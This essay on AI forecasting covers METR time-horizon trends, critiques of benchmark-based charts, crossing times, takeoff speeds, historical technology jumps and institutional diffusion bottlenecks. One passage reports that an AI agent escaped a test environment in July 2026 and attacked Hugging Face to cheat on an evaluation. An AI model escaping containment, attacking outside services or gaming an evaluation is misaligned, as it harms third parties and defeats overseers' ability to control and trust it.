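The authors now all think 2027 is the likely year, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

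These methods agree more closely than independent ones would, because several use Anthropic's data and the last assumes METR's result. When Lifland and colleagues also required their model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, it predicted later dates. It therefore matters a lot where the true figure lies within METR's range. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, so a value near the bottom of METR's range would have surprised few people.

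### Shorter horizons in everyday work

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that test scores greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete with 80 per cent success. It compares horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 100 times as long as either company's.

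Naam also gives 26.7 hours as the extrapolated horizon of the best model on 1 September, and says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. These larger ratios are less informative because they compare the best model from any company with whatever each company was using.

METR would expect some of this gap. Its test tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The human completion times it uses also come from people new to the project, who take longer than an employee who knows the code. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

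If the gap were constant, AI performance on everyday research would improve as fast as performance on the tests. It would be about a year and a half behind, since a factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening. He cites OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the charts overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. However, this evidence covers only four months at one company, a much shorter record than the one behind METR's trend.

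Naam lists three replies from critics. The first is that the index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection has some merit, since converting an index score into a horizon at 80 per cent success adds error at each step. But only a very large error would produce a factor of 33.

The second reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, METR's finding about Anthropic could still be right, since Naam's data do not test it, but that would not justify applying the same forecasts to the whole industry.

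The third reply is that real work includes requests nobody could complete as stated, whereas METR checks its tasks before using them. If 15 per cent of tasks are impossible, an AI system must complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than 20 per cent are impossible, no system can reach 80 per cent, and every system's horizon at that success rate is zero. Even a modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap in level. It explains less of the slow growth, unless that share was rising.

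### Knee, breakpoint or neither

A linear chart of task time horizons has an obvious knee, but the knee moves when the chart is extended, as it did for the robots. If the horizon doubles every 196 days from the release of GPT-2 in February 2019, the knee is in August 2023 on a square chart that ends in March 2025, when METR published its original paper. Extending the chart to November 2026 moves the knee to February 2025.

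The change in 2024 is a good candidate for a breakpoint. It appears as a steeper slope both on a logarithmic scale and on an index built from different tests, and the new training methods are a plausible cause. The date is uncertain by months, and the uneven time-horizon axis may have exaggerated the change.

A gradual shortening of the doubling time could look similar. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which looks more like a gradual decline than a single drop. But if the doubling time had kept shrinking at that pace, it would have fallen to about 100 days or less in 2026. The reported 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than METR's revised estimate of 89 days for 2024 and 2025. These figures fit one change followed by steady growth at least as well as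 they fit continuous acceleration, and they don't support hyperbolic growth.

The change at Anthropic could be a second breakpoint, a jump, or some of each. On METR's graph, Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If Mythos was only a jump, gains should return to about 15 points a year, and scores after six months would be 7 points lower than if the faster rate had continued. That difference should be easy to see, since what appear to be versions of the same model score within 2 points of each other. If the jump was followed by dprkay's gentler slope, gains would be about 25 points a year, and scores after six months would differ from METR's trend by only 2 points.

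## When would change look instantaneous to the people living through it?

Change looks instantaneous when it ends before people have time to notice it and respond. It can still take some time, and even Kurzweil accepts that growth stays finite. We can therefore test the claim that change will look instantaneous by comparing how long a change takes with how long people need to react.

### Crossing time

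The crossing time is how long a quantity takes to grow from a chosen low level L to a chosen high level H. For exponential growth with doubling time T, the crossing time is T · log₂(H/L), which follows from the earlier formula for dating a threshold.

An exponentially growing quantity takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, doubling times to grow from 1 per cent of a given level to 100 per cent. The 1 per cent mark can represent the point where people could first notice the change, and the 100 per cent mark the point where it is too late to prepare.

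| Doubling time | Crossing time from 1% to 100% |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 13.3 years |
| 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 3.6 months | 2.0 years |
| 1 week | 6.6 weeks |
| 1 day | 6.6 days |

The task time horizon of AI has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and the latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law and put it into effect could respond in time at the slower pace but not at the faster one. Someone who reads the news every week would have plenty of warning at either pace. Whether a change looks sudden therefore depends on who is watching and how often.

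Noticing a change while it is smaller helps, though less when growth is fast. If people can detect it at 0.1 per cent of the level instead of 1 per cent, they notice it 3.3 doubling times sooner. That is almost two years if the doubling time is seven months, but only 23 days if it is a week.

### Doubling times that keep shrinking

If the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, growth will eventually outrun any response. The best-known example of this idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), an online message, he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. The blogger Papworth quotes its opening, where Yudkowsky starts with computing speed doubling every two years, then changes this to every two years of work, and then to every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience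 them.

As in Worley's loop, AI systems do the research and think faster with each new computer. The first doubling after they reach human level takes two years. The next takes one year, then six months, three months and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After t years, the researchers think 4/(4 − t) times as fast as they did at the start. This is hyperbolic growth, with φ = 2 in the earlier equation. The first hundredfold increase in speed takes almost the whole four years, the second takes two weeks, and the third takes three and a half hours. Observers would have years of warning before change looked instantaneous.

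In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other, but they would reinforce each other. If each new generation were twice as fast as the last and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would become infinite within the same four years.

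The series depends on four premises: that AI systems can do the research, that they speed up in step with the computers they run on, that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, and that only thinking takes time.

The last premise is the easiest to dispute. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking and six months of building factories and testing chips, and faster thinking cannot shorten those six months. Successive doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, approaching six months instead of zero. Growth becomes ordinary exponential, with a crossing time of 3.3 years.

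The premise of equal effort could fail too. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent rise in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent rise in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 21 per cent above where it started.

He also points out that physics rules out infinite speed, but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near the limit. A distant limit would leave the change almost as sudden, since the tenth doubling, which brings the researchers to about a thousand times their original speed, takes only a day and a half.

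Yudkowsky later doubted that computing speed limited chip progress. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he expects that chips would double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen if Intel's engineers had much faster computers, and every nineteen if they had much slower ones. However, those engineers would still think at human speed, so this objection applies more to computers used as tools than to computers that do the thinking.

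Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity in 2021. According to Chalmers, he had marked it obsolete by 2010, and he now writes that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of chip capacity. The failed date does not refute the series, because its four years start only when AI systems can do the research.

Growth has sped up before without looking instantaneous. In a comment on Felten's post for CITP, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. He asked whether there was room for growth of 10 or 100 per cent. A hundredfold increase takes 463 years at 1 per cent a year, 48 years at 10 per cent, and 6.6 years at 100 per cent. Even if an economy doubled every year, people would have time to notice the change, because a hundredfold increase would take longer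 than most governments stay in office.

### Steady progress that enters the human range

Change can also look sudden when nothing speeds up. Sandberg gives a formal version of an argument by Yudkowsky that people overlook progress in AI until it comes close to human ability. Human intelligence stays constant in this model, while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year:

Y(t) = a + b·t.

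People are poor at telling apart minds much less intelligent than their own, but they are sensitive to differences near the human level. Suppose a machine's intelligence Y grows linearly with time t, so that Y = a + b·t. If how impressive the machine seems is proportional to e^Y, that impression grows exponentially, as e^(a + b·t).

Suppose an AI system's score on a test starts at zero and rises by 10 points a year, and that people score between 950 and 1,050. The system is worse than everyone for the first 95 years, and ten years later it is better than everyone. People who look only at whether it can beat a human would see no change for most of a century, then a radical change within a decade.

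Chess comes close to this pattern. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), a survey of sudden technological advances by the research group AI Impacts, found that the best chess programs' ratings never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Yet during that period, Kasparov went from scorning computer chess to losing to a computer in five years.

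The argument works best when the range of human ability is narrow compared with the range machines have to cover. It also assumes without proof that impressions grow exponentially with ability. Psychologists have tested some related questions.

### How well people read growth

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers and graphs by intuition. One series was a pollution index with yearly values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and participants had to estimate the value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure.

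A forecast that is only a tenth of the true value is a smaller mistake when measured in time. The pollution index would reach 2,200 about 2.3 years earlier than forecast. Faster growth shortens this gap, but it also leaves less time to respond.

Participants in the experiment made larger errors when a series grew faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience of growth improved their estimates. The experiment does not show that people living through a change would make errors of the same size, because they could revise their forecasts every year.

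Logarithmic charts should help, but many readers misunderstand them. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Alessandro Romano, Chiara Sotis and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to see coronavirus deaths on a linear or a logarithmic scale, then asked them which of two weeks had more deaths. About 84 per cent of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41 per cent of the logarithmic group, who were also worse at predicting later deaths.

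The kind of data people see also affects how they judge a change. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), by Grace Liu, Jake Snell and colleagues, reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a town's temperatures over the years, and others saw only whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both charts reflected the same warming trend. Those who saw the lake data judged the impact of climate change to be greater, by 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time.

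Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no charts created an illusion of a sudden shift. News about AI is often yes-or-no too, such as whether a program beat the champion. Progress that looks gradual in test scores can therefore look abrupt in headlines, although the effect may differ in size from the one found for climate charts.

### Thresholds and historical jumps

A threshold can also produce a real jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic this way. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the record-holding ocean liners did not reach until 1909. But aeroplanes could not compete on that route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When they managed this in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of steady improvement in aeroplane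 speed showed up in the Atlantic crossing record on a single day.

A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to be far faster than any bomber, and anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump. It looked for promising cases, collected historical data on 38 trends, and compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. If a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump was worth 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

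They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps:

| Event | What changed | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure rose from about 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Short messages took hours instead of over a week | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship weighed about five times as much as any before | About 400 |
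| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Fast messages returned after the first cable failed | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Shells rose about 25 miles instead of 1 | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing was about four times as fast as by liner | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Much longer span between supports | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight went from about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | About 7,000 |
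| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York took 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | About 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature rose from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump. On average, each trend had one per thousand years. AI Impacts treats these rates as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because its researchers picked trends they suspected had jumps.

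The size of some jumps depends on the trend they are measured against. Warships had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Growth did not continue along the curve, and nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

A measurement can also jump with little effect on everyday life. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its cargo holds. Conversely, penicillin was a great medical advance, but it did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

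The second telegraph cable brought the change that came closest to being instantaneous. It carried its first messages less than a day after the ship that laid it arrived. But the promoters had publicly failed several times before, so the change did not come as a surprise.

These findings are weaker evidence about AI than the rates suggest, because measuring jumps in years of progress makes them easy to find in slow trends and nearly impossible to find in fast ones. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, a hundred-year jump would require 171 doublings at once, and even a ten-year jump would require a 145,000-fold increase. An AI system could therefore astonish everybody and still not count as a jump by this definition. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in image recognition when AlexNet, the program that drew wide attention to modern neural networks, appeared in 2012.

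### Soft and hard takeoffs

Writers on the singularity use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Vinge (2005) distinguished two kinds. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides takeoffs into three categories by duration in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Vinge's soft takeoff would therefore usually be moderate in Bostrom's terms. The next table lists a sample duration for each kind and the doubling time if ability grows a hundredfold during the takeoff.

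| Kind of takeoff | Sample duration | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (Bostrom) | 30 years | 4.5 years |
| Soft (Vinge) | 5 years | 9 months |
| Moderate (Bostrom) | 1 year | 55 days |
| Hard (Vinge) | 100 hours | 15 hours |
| Fast (Bostrom) | 1 day | 3.6 hours |

Only the last two would look instantaneous to an attentive person. A moderate takeoff would happen faster than most legislation could pass, but people would have months to see it happening.

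Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He expects effort to rise as human-level AI attracts money and then begins to improve itself. He also thinks improvement might be easy at that stage, because the AI could quickly read everything on the Internet or run on more computers.

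A commenter in the reading group objected that developers would use such easy gains long before AI reached human level. Language models support the objection, since developers trained them on much of the public Internet while they were still far less capable than people. That leaves self-improvement as the main possible cause of a fast takeoff, and its effect can be small at first. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement.

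Vinge's predictions about warning signs are hard to reconcile. In 1993 he expected the trigger to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". But he also listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity approached, such as machines taking over increasingly high-level work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He wrote that a new idea in science fiction took decades to reach the wider culture in the 1960s, but seemed to take about eighteen months by 1993. If those symptoms come first, people could be surprised only by the exact timing.

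In his 2005 talk, Vinge said he hoped for a soft takeoff and compared a hard one to an avalanche or earthquake. He favoured technology that strengthens human thinking, partly because it might help researchers keep up with events. Such technology would make change look less sudden because people could respond faster, even if the change took just as long.

### The view from within

In The Technium, Kelly argues that people can see a shift to a new level of organisation only from the new level, not while they are going through it. A brain looks like a great leap from the standpoint of a single neuron, but it formed by slowly adding neurons. He expects life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new develops, until people realise that it has been there for a while.

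Kelly illustrates this with a joke about cavemen around a fire. One of them suddenly announces that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. Kelly says the scene could never have happened. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, suggested to him that the change is like waking up, since a dreamer does not know that waking is possible.

The emergence of language is a poor guide to fast change. If it took thousands of years, it was too slow for anyone to notice, because no one lived long enough to see more than a small part of it. Everyone would remember a change that took weeks. Waking up is fast, but it changes the observer as well as what there is to observe. Kelly's argument is therefore stronger for changes in how people think than for changes in what machines can do.

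Altman reaches a similar conclusion in *The Gentle Singularity*. He says wonders "become routine", as when people go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable". As evidence, he says people in 2020 would have found a description of 2025 hard to believe, yet the years between did not feel so strange.

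This kind of adjustment takes time, but Altman also raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. If an ability that now doubles every seven months sped up by the same factor, its crossing time would fall from almost four years to about 20 weeks at a decade per year, or 12 days at a decade per month. People might get used to new wonders every few months, but we can't tell from the experience of 2020 to 2025 whether they could get used to them every few days.

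The scene Kelly thought impossible has arguably now happened. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Elon Musk responded to a post about this and other advances by writing, "We are in the Singularity". Altman said much the same in an interview that month.

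Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI could shut it down. He thought a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. This disagreement matches Vinge's prediction that nobody would be able to agree on when a soft takeoff started. It also shows that people can suspect they are living through such a transition.

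### A year of compressed progress

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects much faster change than Kelly does. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks automating AI research will then produce so much progress in one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

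His main argument is an analogy with AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. They went from struggling with school-level problems to surpassing the best mathematicians on a famous problem in about two years.

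Patel accepts that AI has made less progress in inventing new theories than in solving well-defined problems. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because laboratories mainly want methods that work and can benefit from trying huge numbers of ideas, many borrowed from neighbouring fields. The analogy between mathematics and AI research is weaker for speed, because checking a proof takes little computing power, while testing a new way to train a large model can take a great deal.

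If Patel is right, the change will be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. Kelly's century of apparently ordinary life would be very unlikely, because people would see AI overtake experts in one field after another within a year or so. Altman's account could still hold for individuals, who might find each month's advances manageable. It would fit institutions less well, since many degree courses, budget cycles and legislative processes last longer than a year.

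Patel's change of mind suggests how quickly a well-informed person can notice technological change. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and he revised this over about three months. That is fast enough to notice a takeoff lasting a year while it is happening, but too slow for one lasting 100 hours.

Most people will notice later than Patel did, partly because some of the clearest signs appear inside AI companies. He cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The share therefore doubled, on average, at least once every 39 days. It cannot keep doubling for long because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. It also doesn't measure how much of the company's progress came from the work Claude led.

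Anthropic published these figures in September, when the share had already passed 25 per cent. If the share grew by a constant percentage each month from 1 per cent in February, monthly reports would have shown about 3 per cent in April and 9 per cent in June.

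## How fast does a new capability change ordinary life?

A new capability has usually taken decades to change ordinary life. Someone has to turn it into a product, people have to buy it and reorganise their work around it, and governments have to adapt their rules. The delay has shortened over the past two centuries, and it can now be as short as a few months for work done entirely on computers.

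### From a capability to a changed life

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide this process into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, innovation is the development of products that use them, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the product's spread through the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses programming as an example, where language models are the capability, an AI code editor is the product, and early adoption means individuals making simple apps. The last stage, adaptation, might bring software tailored to every user.

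Before a hospital can use a program that spots tumours in test images, engineers have to connect it to the hospital's scanners and records, and doctors have to check that it works on their own patients. This takes longer the more the hospital's conditions differ from those of the test.

The hospital then has to decide whether to buy the program, which depends on the price, on a budget that managers may set only once a year, and on whether insurers will pay. Buying it changes little if radiologists still read every scan. To save much of their time, managers have to decide which scans the program may handle alone, who checks the doubtful ones and what the radiologists do instead. These choices affect many people's jobs, so reorganisation usually takes longer than the purchase.

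Rules can take the longest. A regulator has to decide whether a program may report on a scan without a doctor, and a court may have to decide who pays when it misses a tumour. Both need evidence from real cases, and evidence about rare mistakes accumulates slowly.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but employs more radiologists than it did in 2016. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, so a program that reads scans replaces only part of their work.

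### One slow step can hold up the rest

The slow steps matter more as the others speed up. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl used this point to argue that people expected too much from machines with many processors. If a share p of a process becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This formula is now called Amdahl's law.

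Suppose a process takes 100 days, and the work that fills 90 of them becomes 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 days, but the other 10 days remain. The whole process takes 10.9 days, so it is only about 9 times as fast.

| Share of the process that speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
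| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Many drugs take more than ten years to reach patients. Suppose one spends five years in research and seven in clinical trials and official review. If AI made the research 100 times faster, those five years would shrink to 18 days, but patients would still wait a little over seven years. The whole process would be only 1.7 times as fast.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is an extreme case. The company settled on the design on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome appeared, so designing it instantly would have saved only two days.

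The same vaccine also shows that a slow step can speed up without any new capability. Testing and review took months instead of the usual years because the developers overlapped the trial's phases and governments paid for production before the results were in. The virus was spreading so widely that the trial soon had enough infections to compare the two groups.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many can run at once. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI helped companies choose better candidates, so that only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. In the example above, patients would notice nothing for about seven years, and then new drugs would arrive at twice the old rate.

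### Four decades for the electric motor

The best-known study of such a delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and electrification did not noticeably raise manufacturing productivity growth until the 1920s.

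In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

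Those gains often required a new building, and few owners would demolish a sound factory to get one. Industries that were expanding and needed new plants anyway electrified sooner. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn how to design for it. David used this history to argue for patience with computers, which by 1990 had done little to raise measured productivity.

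In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. The average lag was 45 years, but steamships and motor ships took more than a century to reach the average country, while the Internet took about eight years.

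Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and that this trend began long before computers. The lag cannot keep shrinking at that rate. Starting from the Internet, which they date to 1983, it would reach zero for a technology invented around 2002 and be negative for later ones, which is impossible.

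Part of the shortening in lags may also come from the choice of data. In records that end in 2003, a technology invented in 1983 cannot have a recorded lag of more than 20 years, so the slowest recent technologies are missing. But lags were already shortening among older technologies, which this problem hardly affects.

The lag measures only how long a technology takes to reach its first users, so a short lag does not mean that the technology has changed many lives. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. A country can have its first mobile phones within a few years, yet most of its people may not own one for decades.

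### The case that institutions will set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern, with its large economic and social effects taking decades. They call AI a normal technology, a category that for them includes electricity and the Internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a better model does not make a hospital reorganise any sooner.

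*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the argument to AI that improves itself. AI helps or harms people when someone uses it, not when a laboratory develops it, and many limits on its power lie outside the system. Doubling an AI company's pace of research, for example, would not shorten a hospital's contract with its current supplier or give a program the legal right to prescribe medicine.

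In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect rapid progress in AI, but think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They place this view between two others. One, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, is that superintelligent AI will overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and expects technology to fit around them.

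They use clinical trials to explain the difference. Someone who expects superintelligence to soon cure nearly every disease overlooks the years that trials take. But pointing to those years should not end the discussion, because regulators could change how they test drugs, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. That would shrink the slow share of the process in Amdahl's law. The argument therefore implies delay only while the institutions stay as they are, and Kapoor and colleagues want them to change.

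They also doubt that AI's test results are good evidence of how well it does open-ended work. In their own evaluation, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Their evaluation covered only one generation of agents, and they plan to repeat it with newer ones.

Ramez Naam, the critic of AI's progress charts, questions an earlier step, whether AI will rapidly speed up its own development. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that progress gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, that maintaining the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to avoid slowing down.

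On the simplest reading of his figure, a gain in AI leads to a further gain only a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a still smaller one. The whole series then adds 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain:

1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11 and 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

AI would still improve quickly because companies keep adding chips and staff, but its progress would not accelerate on its own, so institutions would have more time to respond.

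Other estimates put the loop much closer to the threshold. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong to reach it. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace weakens that point, although one doubling is far less than an explosion. Naam says he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

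The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that it matters much in practice whether an intelligence explosion occurs. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. If he is right, Naam's argument applies more to how suddenly the technology changes than to how much it changes.

### Why AI could spread faster than electricity

Electrification required power stations, cables, motors and often new buildings. AI runs on networks and devices that most people already have, so its first uses need almost no new equipment outside data centres. A company can offer these people a new model on the day it is ready.

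This kind of access speeds up adoption but does not change how organisations work. A law firm can subscribe to an AI system in an afternoon and still take years to change how it trains junior lawyers, charges clients and checks documents. Similarly, in the factories David studied, installing the first motor took less time than reorganising the work around it.

New organisations can skip much of that reorganisation. A firm that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace, just as a new factory in 1920 had no overhead shafts. If such firms grow quickly and take customers from older ones, an industry can change faster than its typical company does. This is harder in medicine, law and education, where a newcomer needs a licence or public approval.

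AI may also remove some of the bottlenecks that slow its own adoption. It can write the software that connects a product to a hospital's records, draft an application to a regulator and help redesign a job. No earlier technology could do this, so past adoption lags may be a poor guide. But the bottlenecks that remain will be the ones AI is worst at removing, such as waiting to see whether a patient relapses or persuading a legislature. By Amdahl's law, these will limit the overall speed of adoption.

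Slow adoption does not guarantee that change will feel gradual, because the technology keeps improving while an institution waits. Suppose a hospital reviews its software every three years. If AI's task time horizon doubles every seven months, AI can do tasks about 35 times as long by the next review. The staff might see no change for three years and then a very large one all at once, even though the capability grew smoothly.

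### More ideas than laboratories can test

Scientists were early to use AI and many of their experiments are slow, so research is a good place to look for bottlenecks. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they reported saving almost seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is enough to do about 1.2 times as much work.

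About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

We would expect a growing backlog if only the first stage speeds up. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and its staff think of nine. If AI helps them think of fourteen, the laboratory tests ten, so its output rises by 11 per cent while the backlog grows by four a month.

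Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it to check a prediction about it. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

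Choosing better experiments could speed up discovery even if the experiments themselves stay slow. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning is abundant, researchers mainly have to decide which simulation or experiment to run next. A test that rules out a line of later work can be worth running even if its result is dull. If one in ten hypotheses is correct and AI could select a set in which two in ten are, the laboratory in the example would make twice as many discoveries from the same ten tests a month.

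Codreanu is optimistic about this, and told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that AI could score hypotheses by how feasible, novel and valuable they are. But about half of the scientists in the survey said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. If the hypotheses that are easiest to test score highest, researchers could clear their backlogs without finding much that is new.

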